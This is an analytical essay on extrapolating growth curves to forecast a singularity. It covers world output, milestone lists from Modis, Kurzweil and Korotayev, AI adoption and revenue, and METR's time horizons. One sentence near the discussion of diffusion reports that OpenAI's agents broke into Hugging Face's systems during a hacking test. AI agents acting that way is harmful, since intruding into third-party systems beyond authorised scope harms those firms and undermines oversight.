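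Roodman tested the effect of errors. He gave the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. When he then cut the oldest figures to 37% of their values, with smaller cuts for later ones, the median explosion date moved to 2050. When he instead multiplied the oldest figures by 2.7, again with smaller changes for later ones, it moved to 2043.

These tests shift all the ancient figures in one direction without changing the method researchers used to construct them. For years before 1500, Roodman filled gaps in output per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows incomes falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. DeLong relied on population even more. According to Hanson, DeLong filled in missing output figures using the relation between population growth and output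 per person from roughly 1850 to 1950. The output and population series are therefore not independent, which makes it less surprising that Johansen and Sornette found similar critical dates for both.

The other objection is that a world total combines separate regions. These grew at different rates, and their total can appear to accelerate even if no region does. Before 1500, an idea from Mexico could not raise food production in China, so the world was not a single population in Kremer's sense. Von Foerster and colleagues preferred world totals because local fluctuations and migration largely cancel out in them. Johansen and Sornette compared the world to a material under stress, where one can predict a break better from the combined noise of all the small cracks than from a close study of any one crack. The comparison assumes that the parts interact, and the objection is that the world's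 regions did not do so before they had regular contact.

Roodman considered fitting regions separately but decided against it because the records for the Americas and Africa are too thin, and Eurasia dominates the total so heavily that fitting it alone would change little. This reasoning accounts for the isolation of the Americas but not for differences within Eurasia, where growth in China and Europe often diverged.

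However, averaging across regions cannot by itself explain how world population growth reached 2% a year. For that to happen, some region would have had to grow at least that fast all along, and 2% annual growth over two thousand years multiplies a population more than 10^17-fold. Growth must therefore have accelerated within regions too. Averaging can still change the shape of the curve, and a modest change is enough to move the date of a fitted singularity by decades.

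## Lists of milestones in history

World population and output are countable in principle, but forecasters who want to extend the record back to the first stars have only lists of events. The gaps between these events shrink from billions of years to decades. In the early 2000s, Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, and Ray Kurzweil drew opposite conclusions from the same list. Modis thought that change had just passed its fastest point, while Kurzweil thought that it was accelerating towards a singularity.

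### Modis's 28 milestones

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) combined 13 lists of turning points in the history of the universe. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a chronology from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Modis compiled the thirteenth himself, partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century. He sorted the 302 dates into time intervals that widened towards the past and treated each cluster of dates as one milestone. The resulting 28 milestones run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, both of which he dated to 1995.

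He then defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, it follows that:

increase in complexity = constant / years until the next milestone

Nobody measures complexity in this procedure. It is the reciprocal of a waiting time, so it becomes infinite if the wait shrinks to zero.

Modis plotted these increases against the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on) instead of the year. He fitted an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the slope of a logistic. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, though neither figure is low enough to reject a curve. Its inflection point came at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. After that, milestones would arrive further apart, with waits of 38, 45, 69 and 124 years. Because a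 logistic curve is symmetrical, he concluded that the universe was about halfway through its life.

The evidence for this inflection point comes almost entirely from one gap between milestones. The exponential fit implies gaps of about 130 years after the industrial revolution, 61 after modern physics and 29 after the cluster of nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor. The gaps in the list are 123, 50 and 45 years, so only the last is much longer than the fit implies. Modis relied mainly on his own list for the twentieth century, and he assigned the error bars for that period arbitrarily. If he had dated the Internet to 1969, when engineers first connected computers on its forerunner, the Arpanet, the last gap would have been 19 years and there would have been no slowdown.

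Modis also tried his method on a separate list of 13 events by Richard Coren, which gave an inflection point around 1860. He considered this very good agreement with 1990, given how coarse Coren's list was, but conceded that it must be a coincidence. The 130-year difference is tiny on a scale of billions of years, but it is far too large to show whether change is speeding up today.

### Kurzweil's reading of the list

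Modis (2012) writes in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that a central graph in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* uses Modis's data. Kurzweil plotted the time to the next event against the time before the present on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, which he took as evidence that change would go on accelerating.

The pattern is hyperbolic, although Kurzweil called it exponential. The curve that Modis fitted is also hyperbolic in time, because it is exponential only in the number of the milestone. Each wait between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, so even infinitely many waits add up to a finite time. Modis noticed that all future milestones would then have to arrive before 2026. He thought this absurd and counted it as a second argument for the logistic curve.

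*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the data fit both the first half of a logistic curve and a run-up to a singularity. The data therefore could not settle the two authors' disagreement about what would happen after the list ended.

### Is every exponential an early S-curve?

Modis also makes a more general argument that does not depend on milestones. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, he argues that every exponential describing real growth is part of some logistic curve. By the time growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is 15% above the logistic, which an observer should notice. Below about 10% of the ceiling, he thinks, a process can still easily be cut short and is too immature to affect society seriously. If he is right, a trend that already matters and still looks exponential can grow only another 7 to 10 times before it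 reaches its ceiling.

The first step is reasonable if it means only that growth in a finite world must end. It does not follow that growth will end soon or along a logistic curve. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will turn into S-curves, but expects this to happen after the singularity, so the two disagree about the height of the ceiling. The 10% rule can't settle that disagreement, because calculating 10% of the ceiling requires knowing the ceiling. Computing per dollar already mattered a great deal in 2000, and it rose about 60-fold by 2014 even on the lower of the two estimates given earlier.

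The ceilings that Modis gave in 2012 are a fairer test, and the results are mixed:

- **AIDS.** A logistic curve fitted to American data up to 1988 put the ceiling at 2.3% of all deaths. The data agreed well until 1995, and deaths then fell as treatment improved.
- **Internet users.** He thought the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, and that the world outside America and the European Union would level off at 33% within ten years, at least for a time. About 90% of American adults were online by 2019, and about two-thirds of the world's population by 2023.
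- **Transistors.** He expected the number on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before growth stopped. The latest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, though it combines a processor with graphics.

The internet forecast failed even though it concerned an adoption curve, whose true limit of 100% was known in advance.

A logistic curve fits world population data since 1950 well and projects that population will be nearly stable at around 9 billion by 2040. Modis fitted another logistic curve to the data from the time of Christ to 2000, and its ceiling was 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%. Even the bottom of that range is nearly fifty times 9 billion. Modis suggests that further S-curves might follow the present one. If so, knowing that growth is logistic barely helps to predict how much of it is left.

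### The forecasts and the years since

The 2012 chapter restated the milestone forecasts with dates five years earlier, apparently because the first wait started in 1995 instead of 2000.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |

The exponential fit implied that change would become infinite by about 2023, which did not happen. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis observed that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared. He still expected the next milestone around 2033, perhaps a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

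Modis then changed his mind about AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a milestone that has already happened, comparable to the Internet, and expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) dates the AI milestone to 2023.

By this dating, the wait after the Internet was 28 years. The logistic forecast of 38 years was closer than the exponential forecast of 13, so Modis can claim a partial success. But the 2002 curve allows no wait shorter than 38 years at any date. The 28-year wait he now reports is also shorter than any before it, so by his own formula the Internet's contribution to complexity is the largest so far. Change peaked later, and at a higher rate, than he had predicted.

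The new curve covers the milestones since the domestication of fire and peaks at number 13.71, just before the latest milestone, AI. The old one peaked at 27.89, just before the Internet. Modis reports an R² of 0.980 for the new fit, but a close fit is easier to get when the curve has three adjustable parameters and only four of the 13 values are more than a tenth of the largest.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

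Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of "Big History" (history from the Big Bang onwards), took Kurzweil's side on the shape of the curve and Modis's on what comes next. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided one year by each wait to get a rate, y, in milestones per year. The best fit to Modis's list was:

y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This gives about one milestone per millennium around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. The physicist Alexander Panov, working in Moscow, had compiled his own list without knowing of Modis's. Panov's list has 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc, and its equation is y = 1.886 / (2027 − t).

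A hyperbola fits Modis's list with an R² of 0.999, while Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives 0.2755 for an exponential. The exponential is a weak comparison because it has to keep the same doubling time for ten billion years. Korotayev does not expect the rate to become infinite. He thinks 2029 more likely marks an inflection point, after which global evolution will slow down. He may be right, but a hyperbola has no inflection point, so the fit does not support that prediction.

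The equation can also be tested before 2029. If the rate at each milestone determines the wait for the next, milestones as important as the steam engine should have followed the Internet in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Modis counts one such milestone. Someone looking for AI events to match the four dates could probably find one for each, which is a reason to distrust lists compiled after the fact.

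### Why milestones crowd towards the present

At the end of his 2012 chapter, Modis raised a doubt about his own data. A woman had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether people a thousand years from now would agree, or even remember what the Internet was. People know and care more about recent events, and he saw that this alone could explain why the milestones crowd together near the present.

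Suppose that compilers always choose events whose ages halve from one to the next, whatever the year in which they write:

| Age of event (years) | List compiled in 1500 | List compiled in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | about 100 BC | 400 |
| 800 | 700 | 1200 |
| 400 | 1100 | 1600 |
| 200 | 1300 | 1800 |
| 100 | 1400 | 1900 |
| 50 | 1450 | 1950 |
| Singularity | 1500 | 2000 |

An event of age A is followed by the next after A/2 years, so the rate is 2/A milestones per year. In calendar time:

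y = 2 / (date of compilation − t)

This is a perfect hyperbola with its singularity at the date the list was compiled. A list compiled in 1500 would have put the singularity in 1500.

Korotayev's constants of 2.054 and 1.886 are both close to 2. His singularity falls in 2029, whereas Modis counted his ages back from 2000, but the difference hardly affects the fit. For Modis's dates, R² is still about 0.999 if the singularity is moved to 2000, and 0.998 if it is moved to 2100. Even 26 dates drawn at random, evenly on a logarithmic scale over the same range, would typically give about 0.97, because the wait between one event and the next can't be longer than the age of the first. The independence of Modis's and Panov's lists adds little support, because both men were looking back from the beginning of the twenty-first century.

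The effect may have a counterpart in the early universe. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) describes a decelerating pattern in the first few billion years after the Big Bang. Physicists date the earliest events by the time since the Big Bang, and events dated this way cluster near the beginning.

Population and output did grow far faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, and those records don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But the acceleration in a list of milestones could come from real acceleration, from compilers remembering recent events better than distant ones, or from both, and a close fit to a hyperbola can't separate them. A better test would compare lists compiled centuries apart. The pattern would be better explained by real acceleration if the lists all put the singularity at the same date, and by memory if that date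 moved later with the compilers.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, show how easily the predicted date of the singularity moves. They refitted both lists and got 2058 ± 18 years for Modis's and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's. They attribute the 2016 date, which had already passed, to where their data stopped. The 2058 date is 20 years too late because Modis counted his ages back from 2000, while Bellina and colleagues counted the same ages back from 2020, which puts the Internet in 2015. Counted from 2000, their fit would give 2038.

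Bellina and colleagues also cite the 1960 paper on world population to show that predicted dates depend on the last observation. But they misread the margins of error it gave for Charlemagne's and Napoleon's forecasts as the years left until the singularity, so their own refits are better evidence.

They also argue that real events come one at a time and that a step-by-step model has no singularity. Their version puts the next milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of which is after 2058. But each interval in it is about 66% as long as the one before, so if the series continued, infinitely many milestones would occur by about 2103.

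### Innovations per head

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. He found that innovations per person had peaked in 1873 and fallen since. Grinin and colleagues call the debate that followed between Huebner and Modis one of the most notable on the pace of technology.

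Huebner's result depends heavily on dividing by population. World population grew more than fourfold between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per year could have tripled while innovations per head fell. The ratio is still useful if, as Kremer thought, more people produce more ideas, because a fall would suggest that ideas were becoming harder to find. But a history book has limited space, and if it gives each recent decade about the same number of pages, its count of innovations per head will fall whenever population grows, regardless of how much people invent. This bias works in the opposite direction to the memory effect, and no one knows the size of either.

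Any such count also gives every event the same weight, regardless of how many people it reached or how much it improved a machine. Modis dates the transistor to about when engineers invented it, but the Internet to when the public began to use it, a quarter of a century after the first connection. The 45 years between these dates run from an advance in capability to a stage of adoption, so they don't measure progress in either. Most of the evidence that change peaked around 1990 comes from this interval.

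## Counts of AI papers, users and revenue

Forecasters have used counts of AI papers, users and revenue to judge how fast AI is advancing. These are easier to count than milestones, since a list of milestones depends on what its compiler remembers, but none of them measures what an AI system can do.

### Two forecasts from counting papers

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Guangyin Jin and colleagues argue that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Their main evidence is a list of notable AI systems from the website Our World in Data. They fitted the running total of systems from 1950 to 2023 with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research.

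| Wave | Midpoint | Ceiling (number of systems) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third (deep learning) | mid-2024 | 1,665 |

On this reading, AI is now developing at its fastest, and the third wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless researchers make a fundamental breakthrough.

The forecast depends on the third ceiling, which the data barely constrain. The fitted midpoint comes after the last observation, so the data cover only about 42% of the third curve's rise, and less if the true ceiling is higher. Jin and colleagues also fitted academic, industrial and joint projects separately. By their parameters, the three groups add up to about 770 systems in 2023, almost exactly the fitted total, but their combined ceiling is about 1,250, compared with about 1,740 for the curve fitted to the total. The date of 2040 is set by convention at two standard deviations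 after the midpoint, where every logistic curve has covered 97% of its rise.

The three-wave curve has an R² of 0.9996, against 0.945 for an exponential. But it has ten parameters, and the exponential had to keep one growth rate from 1950 onwards, through two long lulls. A fairer test would have replaced only the third wave with an exponential. The closest rival for the total was a log-periodic power law, the kind of formula with a critical date that Johansen and Sornette fitted to world population. Its AIC was 168.9, against 168.6 for the three waves, so a curve built around a singularity fits the total almost as well, although these data supposedly count against one. The three waves did better on the separate groups, by 5 to 70 points.

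Jin and colleagues checked their result against the number of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv from 2008 to 2023, and again found a midpoint in 2024. This agreement is weak support because largely the same people write the papers and build the systems. For papers on computation and language, the fitted midpoint falls in 2022, which implies that the number of new papers per year would start to shrink about when ChatGPT appeared. The closest thing they have to a capability curve is the average number of transistors in new graphics processors, which they expect to saturate after 2035. Magee's example of Moore's early chip data shows how badly such a forecast can fail.

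*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, arrives at a date instead. The blogger collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge
- the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a dollar buys
- the gaps between releases of leading models
- the share of code that AI writes, from figures for the coding assistant Copilot
- the number of AI papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months

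The blogger fitted each series with a hyperbola:

y = k/(T − t) + c

and tried many values of T. If T is very far away, the hyperbola is practically a straight line over the years with data, and four of the five series fitted best that way. Only the count of papers on emergence fitted best at a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. The blogger concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate and that only human excitement is accelerating.

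The claim about machines doesn't follow, because the other four series could hardly have shown acceleration. An MMLU score can't pass 100%. The blogger took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line means exponential growth. The Copilot series has only two points, which a hyperbola with two free parameters fits perfectly for any T. The gaps between releases depend on companies' schedules. The blogger concedes the problems with MMLU and Copilot and says that the date comes from one series. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, correcting them didn't change the date by even a millisecond, because those scores had never affected it.

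The procedure also estimates the date using only series that curve towards a singularity, so it can fail to produce a date but cannot produce evidence against a singularity.

Both analyses use the activity of researchers as evidence about machines. The number of papers depends on how many people work in the field, who pays them and which words are in fashion. The size of a research community and the performance of its machines can therefore grow at very different rates. Magee and colleagues compared performance with patents and found that performance often grew exponentially where patenting did not, which is a reason to expect such differences.

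### ChatGPT's users

Since 2023, OpenAI has published figures for how many people use ChatGPT each week. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists them in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The table adds the implied doubling time between successive figures.

| Period | Weekly users (millions) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 | 6 months |
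| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 | 8 months |
| October 2025 to August 2026 | 800 to 1,000 | about 31 months |
| August to October 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | about 8 months |

In February 2025, growth in ChatGPT's user count looked hyperbolic because the second doubling had taken two-thirds as long as the first. If each later doubling had also taken two-thirds as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings would have taken twelve months in total, and the count would have become infinite in February 2026. The actual count that month was a little over 900 million.

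By August 2026 the series looked logistic. A logistic curve through the figures for August 2024, July 2025 and August 2026 has a ceiling of roughly 1.05 billion, but ChatGPT passed that within two months. The same calculation with the figures for October 2024, 2025 and 2026 gives a ceiling of 1.3 billion, and there is no reason to trust it more than the first.

The slowdown seems to have had causes specific to ChatGPT. According to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, growth slowed in autumn 2025 after users reacted badly to GPT-5 and competition increased. ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. Users who leave for a competitor still use AI, so a ceiling on ChatGPT's users would not be a ceiling on AI use. Adding up the users of every product doesn't give the total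 number of AI users, because many people use several products, and Google counts its Gemini assistant's users (950 million in July) by the month instead of the week.

World population, a little over eight billion, is the only firm limit on the number of ChatGPT users. It allows fewer than three more doublings, and it does not limit how capable the models can become.

### How many firms use AI

The ceiling for firms is 100% by definition, but the measured share depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asked American firms whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI by the old definition in mid-2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share at about 18% by the new definition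 at the end of the year. It also reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. At that pace, 9% would have become about 12% by December, so the new wording probably accounts for most of the jump. Dror Poleg charts the survey on his website, where he marks the change as a break in the series and warns against reading it as growth.

A report that AI adoption had stalled also became outdated when the survey question changed. In November 2025, the Mint article *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that adoption was flat and had fallen sharply at the largest businesses. It estimated that 11% of firms used AI, giving more weight to firms with more workers. With the broader question, the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the employment-weighted share at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026. Much of that increase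 reflects the broader question rather than a rise in firms' use of AI within a few weeks.

The new series is too short and too flat to estimate a ceiling. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share ranged between 17% and 20% from December to early May. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, as summarised by TechInformed, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. If the share rose from 18% to 21% in five months along a logistic curve, five months later it would reach 24.3% with a ceiling of 100% and 23.5% with a ceiling of 30%. The survey can hardly detect a difference of less than one percentage point, even though the higher ceiling implies more than three times as many eventual adopters.

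Adoption is far higher in other surveys. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 78% of the American firms used some form of AI in a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small businesses used it, but these firms had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme and don't represent small businesses in general.

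The same surveys suggest that much of this use is shallow. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 89% of the firms reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Only 15% of the small businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations. A firm that tries a chatbot once and a firm that reorganises around AI both count as one adopter, so a chart of adoption could level off near 100% long before use stops growing.

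### What revenue combines

Revenue does record how much customers use AI, because heavy users pay more. But it mixes several quantities:

revenue = customers × use per customer × price

Better models can raise all three, and so can advertising, new sales offices or a lack of competitors. Because the three are multiplied together, their growth rates add.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had annualised revenue of about $1 billion at the start of 2025. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. An unnamed source told Reuters that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, and the company's own figure in November was $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). The run rate therefore grew slightly more than tenfold a year. A run rate based on one good month can overstate annual revenue,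 but revenue actually received grew as fast. It was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

World output was $118 trillion in 2025. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would pass that figure in 3.2 years, around January 2030. Revenue growth therefore has to slow within a few years, whether AI capability stalls, continues on its current course or accelerates. Only explosive growth in world output could delay the slowdown for long. Anthropic warns investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

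Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. If total revenue rose about 13-fold over the same period, those customers account for roughly 70% of the new total. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, but many of them may be existing customers who crossed the threshold rather than new adopters.

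Most of the growth therefore came from use per customer or from price, but neither measures capability alone. A company's bill may rise because the model can do harder work, or because the company has given the same model to more employees, which is adoption inside the firm. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI developers who trained their own models on Claude's answers.

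### Revenue as a guide to capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless uses revenue to forecast capability. In August 2026, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead added revenue to their model of when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define its arrival as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

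They had previously relied on METR's time horizons, but no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend curves upwards. The group therefore added two more methods. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. The other relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, R, to its score, E, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

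R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, convert that revenue into a score on the index and estimate when AI will reach that score.

Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar has the advantage that forecast revenue grows more slowly if a shortage of data centres slows AI progress, and faster if AI speeds up AI research. Using a logarithm also limits the effect of errors in the revenue threshold. The index rises by about 15 points a year, so a guess at the threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by only about a year.

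The relation between capability and revenue is the weak point, because capability and adoption have both been rising and past data can't show how much of the revenue growth each caused. Nagy and colleagues had the same trouble separating the effects of time and production on cost while production grew exponentially. If the number of customers doubles and the models stay the same, the formula would count the extra revenue as a capability gain of 4.5 points, about four months of progress. Once new customers become scarce, the formula will underestimate capability gains.

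Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledge that the method ignores profit margins and the share of computing power that companies devote to serving customers, and that revenue might not rise exponentially with capability even if those stayed constant. They expect growth to slow soon and assume that revenue now grows five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years. Even at five- to sevenfold, Anthropic's revenue would pass world output in about four years. They give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

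One commenter on the post also pointed out that adoption and generous financing can keep revenue growing while capability stays the same. Another thought competition could hold down revenue however capable the models became. Both are right, so revenue can overstate or understate gains in capability, and the two errors need not cancel out.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. However, they chose the parameters themselves and admit that they may have unconsciously favoured the answers they already believed. Revenue is a useful check on test scores, because few customers would pay nine times as much for something that doesn't work. But a slowdown in revenue over the next few years would be poor evidence that capability had slowed.

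### More code than software

Customers may use AI heavily without producing much. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

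| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at every step towards finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, because people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to release, and more code can't replace that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a very poor substitute for the other.

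A simple version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this constraint is. If A is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing it, both starting at 1, then:

output = [(A^(−3) + H^(−3))/2]^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten, or even infinitely, raises output by 26%. In this model, the number of releases could level off a quarter above its starting point even if the coding tool's capability went through a mathematical singularity. The limit would come from the reviewers, and it would rise as soon as AI could do the reviewing.

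Few people may use the additional software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or users need time to find them. They also lack data on software that companies write for internal use, where much of the benefit could be. They did not assign the AI tools at random, so developers may have adopted AI just as they were getting busier, although placebo tests with other coding tools were meant to detect this.

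Other studies also find modest effects on output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 30 million commits, that AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised code contributions by only 3.6%. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) finds that software packages created after ChatGPT's launch had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for those created in 2014. The rate had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed.

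These results are a reason for caution about the measures that AI companies quote. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the amount of code grew more than any other measure and is the furthest from a finished product.

### Does slow diffusion limit AI?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restate their view that a long causal chain lies between better AI and its effects on society. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, they divide the chain into invention, innovation and diffusion. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. They think most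 progress so far has been invention. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* add that tests of models don't show whether products are useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect transformative effects to take decades. They expect the same even of AI that improves itself, since its benefits and risks would still depend on deployment. Their argument is about AI's effects and doesn't set a limit on its capability, so readers who cite it as proof that AI progress must follow an S-curve have misunderstood it.

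How well Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption fits the evidence depends on what counts as adoption. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, which does not look slow. But executives use AI for 1.5 hours a week and small firms have mostly not integrated it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Earlier technologies did not always take decades to spread. Hybrid corn took over Iowa's fields in about five years, though synthetic fibres needed more than half a century.

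Critics of the argument focus on its assumptions. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks whether developers could build artificial general intelligence without feedback from real workplaces. If they need that feedback, slow diffusion would hold back capability as well as its effects; otherwise, capability could run far ahead of adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* treats the size of current productivity gains as open to dispute, and Demirer and colleagues' estimates can support either side, depending on whether one looks at commits or releases.

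Two further objections are harder to answer. First, AI developers use AI themselves, so they don't have to wait for law firms or hospitals to adopt it. By September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. If AI speeds up AI research, this feedback can therefore occur with only a few adopters. Second, some risks arise before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills.

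## METR's time horizons for AI systems

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tests AI systems themselves rather than tracking papers, users or revenue. It rates each system by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time skilled people need. Its chart of these time horizons is probably the best-known capability curve in AI. Forecasters have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and sigmoids (S-shaped curves such as the logistic) to it, with very different results.

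### How METR computes a horizon

METR's early 2026 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals attempt the tasks under time pressure, and METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates instead.

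Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits the following curve to the model's results:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon.

A model's odds of success on a task are (h/t)^β, where t is the task's length and h is the model's 50% time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. On tasks a tenth as long as h, the odds are 10^0.6, or about four to one, so the model should succeed 80% of the time. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 70 minutes.

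This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and it describes one AI model at one moment. The calculation doesn't use release dates. Every model can have a logistic success curve whether horizons level off, grow exponentially or grow faster than exponentially over the years.

The unit is also easy to misread. One of the method's main developers, writing for METR (2026), stresses that the horizon isn't how long an AI can work on its own. When AI systems succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people whose times METR used also knew little about the code beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A 50% success rate seldom means that a model succeeds on half its attempts at the same task. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on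 the rest. The measured horizon therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* suggests that time horizons may have grown partly because AI systems are run for longer. If so, the trend would still show what the best systems can do, but it would overstate how much more they can do with the same amount of computing.

### The series and its doubling times

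METR first published its horizons in March 2025 and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with the larger suite and retested 14 models. The table gives some of the results, in minutes.

| AI model | Release | Original tasks | New tasks | 95% interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
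| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

The doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts:

| Data since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
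| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest any model from before 2023, so the longest series combines old and new measurements.

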